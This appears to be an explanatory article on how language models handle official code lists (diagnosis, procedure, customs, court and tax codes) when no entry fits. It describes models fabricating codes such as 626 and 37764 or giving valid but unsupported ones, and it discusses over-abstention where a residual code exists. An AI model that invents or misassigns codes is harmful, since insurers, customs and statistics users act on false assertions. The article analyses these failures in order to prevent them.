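# Training language models to decline when no entry in an official code list fits

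## Official code lists and how a language model writes a code

In an official code list, each diagnosis, traded good or type of lawsuit it covers has a short code, so that separate offices record the same thing in the same way. Trained people have traditionally assigned the codes by reading a document and finding the matching entry. Hospitals are now adopting AI systems for this work, and researchers are testing language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on customs codes. Sometimes no entry describes the document, and the correct result is then no code.

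Suppose a law firm's filing software sends a language model a federal indictment for drug trafficking, with instructions to return exactly one code from the US courts' list of civil "nature of suit" codes. The list covers only civil cases, so no entry describes a criminal prosecution. The model returns 626. This number has three digits, like the real codes, and is one above 625, the code for property that the government seizes in drug cases. But 626 is not on the list, and software that checks only for three digits will accept it.

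The indictment is an invented example, but real outputs are similar. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), which tests models on doctors' notes, gives the example of Z99.999W, an answer that has the format of a diagnosis code but matches no actual code. Some real prompts also push the model to answer. The prompt in *Using LLMs for Multilingual Clinical Entity Linking to ICD-10* (2025) tells the model to provide a code for every marked medical term and, when uncertain, to give the most likely one.

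A fabricated code, such as 626 or Z99.999W, is one that a model outputs but that is not in the required version of the list. An unsupported code is in the list but does not describe the item. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025), for example, a model assigned M25.561, pain in the right knee, to a patient whose left knee hurt. Checking a model's output against the list catches fabricated codes but not unsupported ones.

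Either error can be expensive. Hospitals bill by diagnosis code, and Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a test of models on hospital records, cites denied claims and lost revenue as consequences of even minor mistakes. For customs codes, *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive duties, regulatory violations and logistical delays. Governments also compile health and trade statistics from these codes, so each wrong code counts a patient or shipment in the wrong category.

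### Three closed lists

A closed code list is a published, versioned set of codes that the person or program assigning codes may not add to. These lists vary considerably in size and in how much of their structure is visible in the codes.

ICD-10-CM, the US list of diagnoses, is an adaptation of the World Health Organization's ICD-10. The edition in force since October 1, 2026 has 74,879 billable codes, which are codes a provider can put on a claim, according to HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026), a software vendor's comparison of the government files. Every code begins with a three-character category, such as I42 for cardiomyopathy, and can have up to seven characters, with the later ones narrowing the diagnosis. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), both federal agencies, publish the rules for using the list. Under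 their *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), only an entry with nothing beneath it is a code, and only codes are reportable. Such an entry is called a leaf code. Some leaf codes also require a seventh character and are invalid without it, and the letter X is used as filler where the code would otherwise be too short.

An update to the list can turn a leaf code into a heading, which can no longer be reported. Doctors could report dilated cardiomyopathy as I42.0 until September 30, 2026. On October 1, I42.0 became a heading above three new codes: I42.00 (unspecified), I42.01 (familial-genetic) and I42.09 (other). A template that still carries I42.0 now fails validation, although the code was correct for years and appears in many older documents. The same update added 190 billable codes and retired 30. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice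 from a professional association for clinical documentation, counts all 30 as deletions, while HCC Buddy found that 15 had disappeared and 15 had become headings. Whether a code is valid therefore depends on the version, or dated edition, of the list. The version that applies is set by the date of the patient's visit or discharge, which may be months before anyone assigns the code.

According to AOA's *ICD-10 & ICD-11 Updates*, a page for osteopathic physicians, NCHS maintains the list under WHO authorization. CMS, NCHS, the American Hospital Association and the American Health Information Management Association must all approve the guidelines. A hospital cannot create a code for a condition that doesn't have its own.

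The Harmonized System (HS), developed by the World Customs Organization (WCO), classifies traded goods as ICD-10-CM classifies diagnoses. More than 200 countries and economies use it for tariffs and trade statistics, and it covers over 98% of merchandise trade, according to the WCO's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*. Kim and colleagues give its size as 96 chapters, 1,228 headings and 5,612 six-digit subheadings. The digits of an HS code show its place in the hierarchy. The WCO's *Harmonized System* (2024) gives the example of wheat, 10.01, where the first pair of digits stands for Chapter 10, cereals, and the second pair for the first heading in that chapter. The fifth and sixth digits identify subheadings, with zeros where there are none. The fifth heading of Chapter 2 has no subdivisions, so 0205.00 is a complete code and 0205.10 does not exist. The numbering also has gaps because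 some numbers have been dropped in renumbering since 1996, so nobody can tell from neighbouring numbers whether a number is in use.

Governments that join the WCO's *HS Convention*, the treaty behind the system, agree to use the system's headings and subheadings "without addition or modification". They may subdivide goods further, but only beyond the sixth digit. In the IMF's example, a country may split code 2204.21 by alcoholic strength, but it may not put sparkling wine there, because that belongs under 2204.10. An amendment starts as a recommendation from the WCO's Council and is considered accepted after six months unless a treaty party's objection is still outstanding. A company that wants a new code has to persuade its national customs administration, or an intergovernmental organization other than the WCO, to raise the matter. The 2022 edition is still in force. According to the WCO's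 *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026), its successor will have 1,229 headings and 5,852 subheadings and will apply from January 1, 2028.

The nature-of-suit list from the opening example is much shorter than these. Version 3.2 of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Civil Nature of Suit Code Descriptions* (2026), issued in June 2026, contains 93 three-digit codes. They are grouped under headings such as Contract and Labor, but the digits don't reliably indicate the group. Code 460 (deportation) is under Other Statutes, 462 (naturalization applications) under Immigration, and 463 (petitions by immigration detainees) under Prisoner Petitions. The Administrative Office's data staff issue the revisions, and a revision can change what a code covers without changing its number. In December 2024, the title of code 370, Other Fraud, changed from excluding "any property that is not real property"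 to including it. A model that learned the older title would still have the right number for Other Fraud but would wrongly exclude such property from it.

### Writing a code token by token

To find a diagnosis code, a person following the CMS and NCHS guidelines first looks up the term in an alphabetical index and then verifies the code in the full list. The professional coders who prepared the answers for Vals AI could use a commercial lookup tool. A language model without such a tool cannot consult the list, so it writes a code the same way it writes a sentence.

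Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Training on large amounts of text adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that tend to come next. Kim and colleagues set out the procedure for an HS code, with each digit as one token (many models group several digits together, which changes the number of steps but not the principle):

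1. The model takes in the description of the goods and any digits it has already written.
2. It computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary, which includes words and punctuation as well as the ten digits.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token *v* is exp(*s*ᵥ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over the whole vocabulary.
4. The software picks the token with the highest probability, appends it and returns to the first step, until there are six digits. Many other systems draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

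If *x* is the description and *y*₁ to *y*₆ are the digits, the probability of a whole code is a product of six terms:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*₆ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₅)

No term in that product depends on whether the finished code is in the list. For example, after writing 0205, a model may rate 1 above 0 as the next digit because it has learned that neighbouring headings in Chapter 2 have subheadings that begin with 1. The result is 0205.10, which does not exist. Having six digits is also weak evidence that a code is real, because six digits allow a million combinations and the HS uses about one in 178 of them. Kim and colleagues therefore separately count two kinds of invalid output, answers that are not six digits long and six-digit answers that are not in the HS.

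Models often write well-known codes correctly because the training text repeats them so many times. Their errors on other codes show signs that the model assembled the code from parts. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test built on medical guidelines, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to give the code for a rare benign fatty tumour. It wrote 8854/1. The first four digits belong to related tumours, but the final digit means borderline malignancy, whereas the reference answer has 0, for benign. The near misses in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* are consistent with this, since most of them occurred at the last or next-to-last level of the ICD-10-CM hierarchy, after the model had found the right broader category.

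SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms, allows a sharper test. Its identifiers end in a check digit, which a fixed formula derives from the other digits. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined the nonexistent identifiers that models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced. In most settings, more than 99% of these identifiers had the wrong check digit. A random digit would be right about one time in ten, so these are probably not random strings. The models may have written real identifiers with a digit altered, an error that check digits are designed to catch. Whatever the cause, the models were neither copying a stored identifier nor applying the formula.

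Earlier work by Lee and Lindsey suggests that language models often could not recognize codes they had made up. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that models represented medical codes too crudely to distinguish fake ones from valid ones. That finding predates the current generation of models, but people who build on model output still take precautions. In *Synthetic Hospital*, a set of artificial patient records, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) treated the codes a model proposed only as candidates and used fixed rules to match the underlying diagnoses to the official lists.

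A classifier, the older kind of system for this job, computes one score for each code in the list (5,612 for the HS) and returns the code with the highest score. It therefore cannot fabricate a code, but it can still return an unsupported one. It would have to do so with the indictment, since one of the 93 scores is always the highest. Its outputs are also limited to one version of the list until somebody rebuilds it. A language model can produce any string, including 626 or a statement that no code applies. A classifier can give such a statement only if its designers have added a class for it.

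### When a code fits and when none does

Whether a model should use that freedom depends on the item. The nature-of-suit list is short enough to show all four possibilities.

A complaint under the Clayton Act alleges that a corporate merger restricts competition. Code 410, Antitrust, describes it, and the model should return 410.

A suit under the Foreign Agents Registration Act has no code of its own, but it belongs under code 890, Other Statutory Actions. That code is for civil actions under statutes that fit nowhere else, and its description mentions the act. Code 890 is a residual code, an official entry for what the specific entries leave out. A model that declined to give it here would be making a mistake.

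An intake note reads "product liability claim, complaint to follow". Nine codes have "product liability" in their titles, including 315 for aircraft, 355 for motor vehicles and 385 for damage to property. One of them very likely fits, but the note doesn't contain the fact needed to choose between them.

The drug-trafficking indictment is a no-fit item because no entry in the list in force describes it. Even the residual entries cover only civil actions.

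A model should assign no code to the intake note as it stands or to the indictment, but it should reply to them differently. For the note, it should ask what the product was and what it damaged, because the answer will probably lead to a code. Replying only "no code" would drop a case that belongs in the statistics. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a similar medical system, in which a model asks the single most useful question about the clinical facts, or returns an empty question with a reason when no question would help. For the indictment, the model should say plainly that the list has no code for it. No further detail would change that, so a question would waste the lawyer's time.

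Which situation an item falls into depends on the list. ICD-10-CM has entries for some kinds of missing information. If the record establishes pneumonia but not the type, the CMS and NCHS guidelines accept the "unspecified" code, so the coder has a correct code to report even without an answer from the doctor. The IMF describes the HS as a "closed system" that classifies all traded goods, including those that did not exist when it was written. A new gadget therefore always has a code, and the items with no fit are things that are not goods, such as an hour of consulting on an invoice. An update can also move an item from one situation to another. Brugada syndrome, an inherited heart-rhythm disorder, used to fall under the broader I49.8 but has had its own code, I49.81, since October 1, 2026.

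## What official rules say to do when no entry fits

Publishers of code lists give instructions for cases that no specific entry fits, but the instructions conflict from list to list. A surgeon's billing office must not report the code for the most similar operation, but a customs broker must use the heading for the most similar goods when the other rules don't settle the classification. A company filing accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sometimes has to write a new entry itself, which would be fabricating a code in either of the other two lists. A language model that always declines or always picks the closest entry will therefore break some of these rules.

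### Medical procedures: an unlisted code instead of a near match

Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) is the American Medical Association's list of the procedures and services that US doctors bill for. *Understanding the Updated Guidance for Reporting Unlisted Codes* (2024), in the association's newsletter CPT Assistant, reprints the list's rules for services that no code fits. A coder must choose the code that accurately identifies the service, not one that "merely approximates" it. If no accurate code exists, the coder reports an unlisted-procedure code, which is a residual code for one part of the list.

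CPT has many unlisted codes. The surgery guidelines, as Find-A-Code reproduces them, include 47999 for the biliary tract, 48999 for the pancreas and 49999 for the abdomen, peritoneum and omentum. Keyhole surgery on the biliary tract has a separate unlisted code, 47579. The coder still has to match the code to the organ and technique, because an unlisted code from the wrong part of the list is as unsupported as any other wrong code.

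For laboratory tests, the coder may have to search a second section before using an unlisted code. If codes 81000 to 81050 don't specify a urine test, the coder looks next in the chemistry section (82009 to 84830), which has codes for individual substances. The coder reports 81099, unlisted urinalysis procedure, only if chemistry has no code for the substance.

CPT Assistant also gives examples of correct and incorrect uses of unlisted codes. In one operation, a surgeon closes a large leg vein with radiofrequency heat and removes smaller veins through fewer than ten incisions. The first procedure has a code, 36475, but the second has none, so the coder reports 36475 together with 37799 (unlisted procedure, vascular surgery). In another operation, a surgeon repairs a hernia beside the esophagus and stitches the diaphragm during the repair. Code 43281 already covers the repair, including the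 stitching, so adding 39599 (unlisted procedure, diaphragm) would report the stitching twice.

An unlisted code doesn't describe the service, so the coder has to describe it in words. Some insurers also want a comparison code, which is the code of a similar listed procedure. The coder may not report this near match as the answer, but it is useful as supporting information if the claim labels it as a comparison.

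These rules are fairly new. Before 2024, some guidance told coders to report one unlisted code for a whole operation if any part of it lacked a code, and other guidance told them to report the specific and unlisted codes together. Coders also could not report multiple units of an unlisted code, which is now allowed. The 2024 article supersedes everything CPT Assistant previously published on the subject, so a model may have learned a lot of formerly official advice that is now wrong.

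### Diagnoses: "other" and "unspecified"

ICD-10-CM, the diagnosis list, has two kinds of fallback entry. Coders use one when the list has no specific code for the condition in the patient's record, and the other when the record lacks the detail needed to choose a specific code.

Under the CMS and NCHS guidelines, a code titled "other" or "other specified" is for a record that gives details that no specific code covers. The abbreviation NEC, "not elsewhere classifiable", marks these entries. A code titled "unspecified" is for a record that has too little information for a more specific code, and its abbreviation is NOS, "not otherwise specified".

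The new codes for dilated cardiomyopathy include an "unspecified" code and an "other" code. If the doctor wrote only "dilated cardiomyopathy", the coder reports the unspecified code, I42.00. If the doctor named a type that is not familial-genetic and has no code of its own, the coder reports the other code, I42.09. A model that confuses the two will produce a valid code that misreports the record. For example, if it reports I42.00 when the doctor named a type, anyone reading the claim will conclude that the doctor never named one.

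The difference between "unspecified" and "other" codes also determines whether it is worth asking the doctor for more detail. Many codes distinguish left from right, and the guidelines reserve the "unspecified side" versions for rare cases, such as when the record doesn't show which side is affected and nobody can clarify it. For an "other" code there is usually nothing to ask, because the doctor has already given the detail and the list has no entry for it.

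In categories with no "unspecified" code, the "other specified" code may represent both other specified and unspecified cases, so a person who sees only the code cannot tell which one applied.

For a syndrome, the coder first follows the alphabetical index and, if it gives no guidance, assigns codes for the documented manifestations. The correct output for a newly described syndrome might therefore be one code for a seizure disorder and another for a heart defect, with no code for the syndrome itself.

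Because of these fallbacks, diagnoses that fit no entry are rare. The guidelines also apply the list to symptoms, complaints and other reasons for a visit, so even a patient without a diagnosis normally gets a code. The clearest examples of items that fit no entry are things other than diagnoses or reasons for a visit, such as operations, which belong in a procedure list.

### Traded goods: the most similar article

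The Harmonized System (HS) also has residual entries, and its general rules of interpretation assign a place to goods that even those entries don't describe. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) summarizes Article 3(1) of the HS Convention as requiring each party to apply these rules along with the headings and notes.

The WCO's *General rules for the interpretation of the harmonized system* sets out six rules. The first four decide the heading, and the classifier takes them in order:

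1. Rule 1: go by the wording of the headings and the legal notes. The titles of chapters have no legal force.
2. Rule 2: treat an unfinished or unassembled article as the finished one if it already has its essential character, and read a heading for a material as including mixtures of that material.
3. Rule 3: if two or more headings could apply, choose the most specific. If that doesn't settle it, choose by the material or component that gives the goods their essential character, and failing that, take the heading that comes last in numerical order.
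4. Rule 4: if the goods still have no heading, use the heading for the goods to which they are "most akin".

Rule 5 deals with cases and packaging, and Rule 6 repeats the procedure for subheadings. The WCO's note on Rule 4 gives little guidance on what makes goods akin, beyond listing possible factors such as their description, character and purpose.

Rule 4, which seems to permit picking the nearest code, almost never applies. In a legal article on the rule, Michael Smiszek found fewer than twenty rulings based on it in a US customs database of more than 200,000. It is rarely used because the HS has many residual provisions, which customs lawyers call baskets. For example, a plastic object with no heading of its own falls under heading 3926 (other articles of plastic), and similar headings exist for wood, glass, ceramics, iron and steel. If a basket describes the goods, Rule 1 determines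 the code and Rule 4 does not apply.

US customs, for example, classified a pet carriage under heading 8716, which includes "other vehicles, not mechanically propelled". With its fabric carrier, frame, handle and wheels, a pet carriage looks very much like a baby carriage, which belongs under heading 8715. But it isn't a baby carriage, and it does fit the wording of 8716, so the resemblance is irrelevant. A model that matched products to headings by similarity could easily choose 8715.

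Smiszek argues that when Rule 4 does apply, the classifier should compare products before looking at any heading. The classifier should find real articles that resemble the goods, choose the most similar one, and classify that article under the ordinary rules. The goods then take the same heading.

In a 1990 ruling, US customs used Rule 4 to classify chum, a bait that attracts fish, under heading 9507, which covers fishing rods, hooks and tackle. Customs conceded that the drafters arguably meant to exclude natural bait. If the ruling was right, 9507 was the correct code even though its wording does not describe chum. The usual test counts a code as unsupported when its entry does not describe the item, so it needs an exception for Rule 4.

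Smiszek thinks officials sometimes apply Rule 4 too early. In 2017, US customs used it to classify wooden decking panels although heading 4421, other articles of wood, was available. In 1993, a Canadian tribunal likened plastic fishing-tackle boxes to tool boxes and so arrived at heading 3926, the basket heading for plastic articles, which it could apparently have reached directly under Rule 1. These are one author's judgments, and Smiszek notes that courts have given hardly any guidance on the rule. But the wording of Rule 4 makes it a last resort, so a classifier who cites it should be able to explain why no basket heading covers the goods.

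### Business activities, lawsuits and crimes

Self-employed Americans put a six-digit code for their line of business on their tax return. In its *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 1040)* (2025), the US Internal Revenue Service tells them to find the category that best describes the business, then the activity that best identifies its main source of income. This is a looser test than CPT's, since the best description available may not be accurate. Many groups also have an "other" entry, such as 812990 for all other personal services.

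The list ends with 999000, "Unclassified establishments (unable to classify)". This residual code is unusual because it shows only that nobody found a category, whereas 812990 at least shows that the business provides personal services. Code 999000 works like an escape value that the IRS has built into the list. The filer also describes the business in words on another line of the form, so the return still contains some information about it.

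This code was 999999 until January 2023, when the IRS (2023) replaced it with 999000. Individuals may use either number, but business filers must use the new one. A model that learned 999999 from old returns would give an acceptable answer for an individual but an invalid one for a business.

Code 999000 is for businesses that cannot be classified, but some income doesn't belong on the form. Under the instructions, a hobby is not a business, and hobby income is reported on a different schedule. Farmers use Schedule F. If a user asks for the activity code of a hobby, the useful answer is that the income belongs on another schedule, so 999000 would be a mistake.

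The federal courts' civil list has some narrow residual entries, such as 370 for other kinds of fraud, and some much broader ones, such as 890 for other statutes. The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), through which police report crimes to the FBI, has a similar entry, 90Z, for all other offenses. Each of these entries covers only cases within its list's subject, so the drug-trafficking indictment has no code in the civil list.

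### Financial reports: when a filer must add an entry

Companies that file reports with the SEC tag each figure in a format called XBRL, so that software can find the same item in different companies' accounts. The tags come from a standard list, but unlike with the lists above, filers must add their own entry under some conditions.

The SEC rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Interactive Data File submissions*, requires the filer to match each item with an appropriate tag from the most recent version of the standard list. A tag is appropriate only if its definition, its label and its other listed attributes match the information. From there, three outcomes are possible:

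- If everything matches, the filer uses the standard tag.
- If everything matches except the label, the filer keeps the standard tag and must give it a new label.
- If no tag is appropriate for some reason beyond the label, the filer must create a new element.

The rule requires a filer to create a new element "if and only if" no existing tag fits the item. A filer may not create an element because it prefers its own wording, or use a tag whose definition doesn't match the item.

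Suppose a satellite company's balance sheet has a line for deposits on future rocket launches. If a standard tag is defined as advance payments to suppliers and only its name doesn't fit, the company uses that tag and changes the label. If every candidate tag's definition excludes part of what the line contains, the company creates a new tag. It can't merge the line with another instead, because the rule also prohibits changing, deleting or summarizing an item in the tagged version.

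This is a lawful way to invent an entry. It differs from fabrication because the filer presents the new element as the company's own and leaves the standard list unchanged. If a model makes up a tag and presents it as part of the standard list, it has fabricated a code. However, a new element has no counterpart in other companies' reports, so software that compares companies by tag will miss the item.

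### COVID-19 in early 2020

An entirely new disease severely tests a diagnosis list, and COVID-19 is a well-documented example. Within weeks, correct US coding changed for patients with pneumonia that a laboratory had confirmed was due to the new coronavirus, and for patients with a fever who might or might not be infected.

In January, there was no code for the disease anywhere. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on January 30 and convened its classification committee the next day, according to *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (March 2020), a notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. WHO then created an emergency code, U07.1, in the international ICD-10, but this did not add the code to the US version, ICD-10-CM. The United States had 11 confirmed cases by February 3, according to 3M's *2019 novel coronavirus* (2020),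 a post on a coding blog. Coders had only the general rules for these patients, but the rule for "other" codes gave them a usable answer because ICD-10-CM already had an entry for "other coronavirus" as the cause of a disease.

On February 20, interim guidance from the CDC confirmed this approach. For the patient with confirmed pneumonia, the coder was to assign J12.89, other viral pneumonia, and B97.29, which records that an "other coronavirus" caused an illness coded separately. Both are residual codes, and together they were the list's closest match to the diagnosis. A patient with acute bronchitis got J20.8 and B97.29, and one with acute respiratory distress syndrome got J80 and B97.29.

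The CDC also advised that code B34.2, "Coronavirus infection, unspecified", would generally be inappropriate, though a coder searching for "coronavirus" might well have chosen it. All the cases had been respiratory, so the site of the infection was known and "unspecified" would have been inaccurate.

For the patient with a fever and only suspected COVID-19, B97.29 was the wrong code. The coder was supposed to report the reason for the visit, such as R50.9 (fever, unspecified) or Z20.828 (contact with a communicable viral disease). These codes were correct because they did not record a diagnosis of COVID-19.

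The same day, the CDC announced in *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (February 2020) that U07.1 would enter the US list with the next annual update, on October 1. On March 18, after WHO had declared a pandemic (March 11) and the US government had declared a national emergency (March 13), the CDC moved the date up to April 1. In its notice, it described the change as an unprecedented exception to the normal update process.

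In the second half of March, U07.1 was in the international list and in the news, but US coders could not yet use it. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) told its members to keep reporting the patient's condition with B97.29 until April 1. Under the definition in the first section, U07.1 on a claim for a March 20 visit was a fabricated code because the required version of the list did not include it.

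From April 1, the coder used U07.1 (COVID-19) and J12.89 for the patient with pneumonia and confirmed COVID-19. The CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Coding and Reporting Guidelines* (2020), which applied until September 30, generally put U07.1 first when COVID-19 was the main diagnosis. A person with a positive test and no symptoms also got U07.1. For the patient with a fever and a suspected infection, the coder still could not use U07.1 and had to code the symptom or exposure instead.

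*Use of and Comorbidities Associated With Diagnostic Codes for COVID-19* examined US insurance claims for about 19 million patients from January to September 2020. Hospitals stopped using B97.29 soon after U07.1 was introduced, but some other providers kept using it. A search for U07.1 alone after April 1 missed 9,714 patients who had only the old code, or 3.4% of the 286,161 with either code. B97.29 was still valid, so checking that each code was on the official list would not have caught the error.

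### What residual codes hide

Residual codes are usually criticized for putting unlike things under one label, and B97.29 is a good example. Coders used it for other coronavirus infections in 2018 and 2019, and in early 2020 they also used it for COVID-19, under the same number and title. The claims study could detect the change only from patients' other diagnoses. Six of the ten diagnoses that most often accompanied B97.29 in 2020 were conditions that the CDC guidance associated with COVID-19, compared with one of ten in the two earlier years.

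Unlisted codes also hide how often procedures are performed. According to Radiology Today, doctors once used them to report both contrast-enhanced ultrasound and elastography, which measures tissue stiffness, because neither had its own code. Nobody could have counted either procedure reliably from those codes alone, yet the people who decide whether something deserves its own code need to know how often it occurs.

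The criticism is fair, but it is a poor reason to choose a specific code that doesn't fit. If coders had recorded COVID-19 under the name of another virus, they would have hidden the new disease and inflated the count of the old one. The loss is much smaller when the record includes a description next to the code, as CPT and the IRS form require. Most of the damage occurs later, when somebody copies the codes into a database without the descriptions.

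### The rules side by side

The table gives each list's rule for items that no specific entry covers. In every list except the SEC's, the person assigning the code can't add a new one.

| List | Rule for uncovered items | Who may add entries |
|---|---|---|
| CPT (procedures) | Report the unlisted code for the right section and describe the service; never use an approximate code | American Medical Association |
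| ICD-10-CM (diagnoses) | Use "other" if the list lacks the detail and "unspecified" if the record does; code an unindexed syndrome by its manifestations | NCHS, under WHO authorization |
| Harmonized System (goods) | Use a basket provision if one describes the goods; otherwise use the heading for the most similar goods | WCO members, by amendment; countries may subdivide beyond six digits |
| IRS activity codes | Choose the best description, including "other" entries; use 999000 if unable to classify | IRS |
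| Civil nature of suit | Use the relevant "other" code, such as 890 for statutory actions; criminal cases have no code | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| NIBRS (crimes) | Use 90Z for all other offenses | FBI |
| SEC XBRL tags | Relabel a tag if only its label is wrong; create an element if no tag is appropriate | The filer, for its own report and only under those conditions |

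## What the assistant should return instead of an invented code

When no entry fits, official rules usually give a human coder other options, such as using an unlisted code or calling the surgeon. A language model may have fewer options, because the software that reads its output may accept only a code.

Suppose a surgeon removes varicose veins from one leg through six small incisions. The clinic's billing software sends the operation note to a model with instructions to return exactly one CPT code. CPT has a code for this operation with 10 to 20 incisions (37765) and one for more than 20 (37766), but no specific code for fewer than 10. The model might continue the pattern downwards and return 37764, which is not in CPT.

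### Seven other replies

The right reply depends on what the software accepts and what the note contains. Some software would accept any CPT code, while other software might give the model a short menu of the clinic's usual codes that leaves out 37799, the unlisted code for vascular surgery. The replies in curly brackets are in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read.

| Reply | Full text | When it is appropriate |
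|---|---|---|
| Nearest valid code | `37765` | Never, under CPT's rules |
| Residual code | `37799` | The software accepts 37799 |
| Escape value with a reason | `NONE: six incisions; 37765 starts at 10 and the menu omits 37799` | The menu omits 37799 but includes NONE |
| Structured refusal | `{"status": "no_code_assigned", "reason": "Six incisions. 37765 starts at 10 and the menu omits 37799."}` | The menu omits both 37799 and NONE |
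| Suggested label, marked as unofficial | `{"code": "NONE", "suggested_label": "Vein removal, one leg, fewer than 10 incisions", "official": false}` | The format has room for a description |
| Question | "How many incisions did the surgeon make? The code depends on the number." | The note omits the number and somebody can supply it |
| Prose | "I can't choose a code from this menu. The surgeon made six incisions, 37765 starts at 10, and the menu omits 37799, the unlisted code for vascular surgery." | A person will read the reply |

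If the software accepts 37799, the code for unlisted vascular surgery procedures, the assistant should return it, and the clinic describes the operation on the claim. Declining would then be over-abstention, because a valid code exists. The nearest specific code, 37765, is wrong even if the software rejects 37799, because CPT's instructions prohibit using a code that only approximates the procedure.

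If the menu omits 37799, every code on it is wrong and the model has to decline. The best way is to use an escape value, because the developer has planned for it and the software can pass the note to a person. Without an escape value, the model can still return a structured refusal, a term from *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a test of how models fill in forms. This breaks the required format, but developers can write a program to recognize it and display the reason. A refusal in prose is just as honest, but a program that expects a code will probably treat it as a crash.

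The suggested label helps whoever codes the note next, and a clinic that collected such labels could show how often it performs a procedure that has no code. The label has to stay out of the code field, or someone may later mistake it for an official entry.

The question is useful only if the note omits the number of incisions, because the answer would then settle the code. Nobody is there to answer during an overnight batch job, so the model should put the question in a field that a coder will read in the morning.

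### The argument for declining

The hardest case is a menu with neither 37799 nor NONE, because the instruction demands a code and every available code is wrong. The argument for declining anyway has four premises:

1. An assistant that returns a code is asserting that the list contains the code and that the code describes the item.
2. The reader relies on both assertions.
3. The assistant knows that at least one of them is false.
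4. An assistant should not give a reader a false assertion to rely on when it could decline.

Each premise faces a serious objection.

One objection is that the user may have asked for a best guess. In that case, by returning 37765 the assistant is claiming only that it was the closest code it found, which is true. This is a good objection if the user did ask for a guess and nobody else will use the answer. But "return exactly one code" specifies a format, and a user who writes it probably expects the code to be right. The insurer also receives only the code, without the conversation in which somebody agreed to a guess. And a request for a guess can't justify returning 37764, because the user wanted a guess at which CPT code applies, and 37764 isn't a CPT code.

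Some code lists require the nearest entry when none fits exactly. Under Rule 4 of the Harmonized System (HS), for example, a correct code may not describe the item. The premise that returning a code means claiming it describes the item is therefore wrong as written. The claim should be that the list's own rules assign the item to that code. For CPT, this still requires an accurate description, so 37765 still fails. For the HS, a near match can be correct, and the argument is no reason to decline it.

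The prospect of human review is a better argument for flagging that no code fits than for hiding it. Many reviewers don't have time to compare every code with the operation note, so they look hardest at whatever seems odd. The code 37765 would not seem odd on a claim for vein removal, but a reviewer who saw NONE would go straight to the note. If the reviewer does reread every note, declining adds little work, since they would have checked the note anyway.

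**An assistant without a lookup tool often can't tell whether a code is in the list.** But having no good reason to believe a code is correct is also a reason not to assert it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives a similar example about MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a fixed formula computes from a text. A model may give the hash of "hello" from memory because that hash appears all over the web. For "gremlin", it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash is a violation, and giving it without any qualification is a worse one. Similarly, a model may have memorized the common codes but have no sound basis for giving a rare one.

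How sure a model should be before it returns a code depends on the costs of declining and of returning a wrong code. Suppose it costs $5 for a person to handle a declined note and $100 to correct a wrong code that nobody caught at first. If *p* is the probability that the code is correct, returning it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $100, which is less than $5 only if *p* is above 95%. When the note records six incisions and the code is 37765, *p* is zero because the note rules the code out.

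One objection to declining is that a refusal may halt a batch job. If one unreadable reply stops the software, 9,999 other notes may go uncoded overnight, which may do more immediate harm than one false code. However, the clinic will notice a stopped job and can run it again, whereas it may never notice a false claim. The developer can also prevent almost all of the harm by adding an escape value or having the software set aside any reply it can't read. The problem is therefore mostly badly designed software, which is a better reason for the developer to change the format than for the model to return 37765.

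An assistant should decline when the list's rules permit no code for the item, or when it has too little reason to think its candidate code is right, unless the user has explicitly asked for a guess and no later reader will mistake it for a finding.

### Which error is worse

An invented code such as 37764 is embarrassing but fairly harmless for the clinic, because software that checks it against the current CPT list will reject it and somebody will have to code the note again. If the assistant instead returns 37765, a valid code that doesn't match the operation, the claim will pass that check. The insurer may then pay for a larger operation than the surgeon performed, and an auditor who finds several such claims may suspect deliberate overbilling. In customs work, a valid code for the wrong goods can lead an importer to pay the wrong duty.

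Fabricated codes are also easier to find later. A computer can find every one in a database within minutes by comparing the database with the right versions of the list, whereas somebody has to reread the operation notes to find every case in which 37765 was wrong.

In most systems that look codes up in the official list, an unsupported code is more dangerous than a fabricated one because the lookup doesn't stop it. If software checks only that a code has the right number of digits, as in the example of the drug-trafficking indictment, fabricated codes get through too. A code outside the list can also be more informative than an unsupported one. U07.1 on a US claim from March 20, 2020, was invalid on that date, but it correctly identified the patient's disease.

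Forbidding only invented codes can increase the number of wrong codes that reach insurers. Suppose a model codes 1,000 notes, 50 of which have no correct code on the permitted menu, and it never declines. It gives 30 of them invented codes and 20 of them codes that are on the menu but that the note doesn't support. A lookup against the menu catches the 30 invented codes, so 20 wrong codes reach insurers. The developer then tells the model to use only codes on the menu. The model complies but still never declines, so all 50 notes get unsupported codes that pass the lookup. The fabrication rate falls from 3% of outputs to zero, but the number of wrong codes that reach insurers rises from 20 to 50.

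These numbers are invented, and a real model might decline some of the notes after such an instruction. But the fabrication rate alone would not show whether the model had learned to decline or had switched to plausible but wrong codes. An instruction that bans invented codes also needs to allow the model to return no code.

### What developers ask of their models

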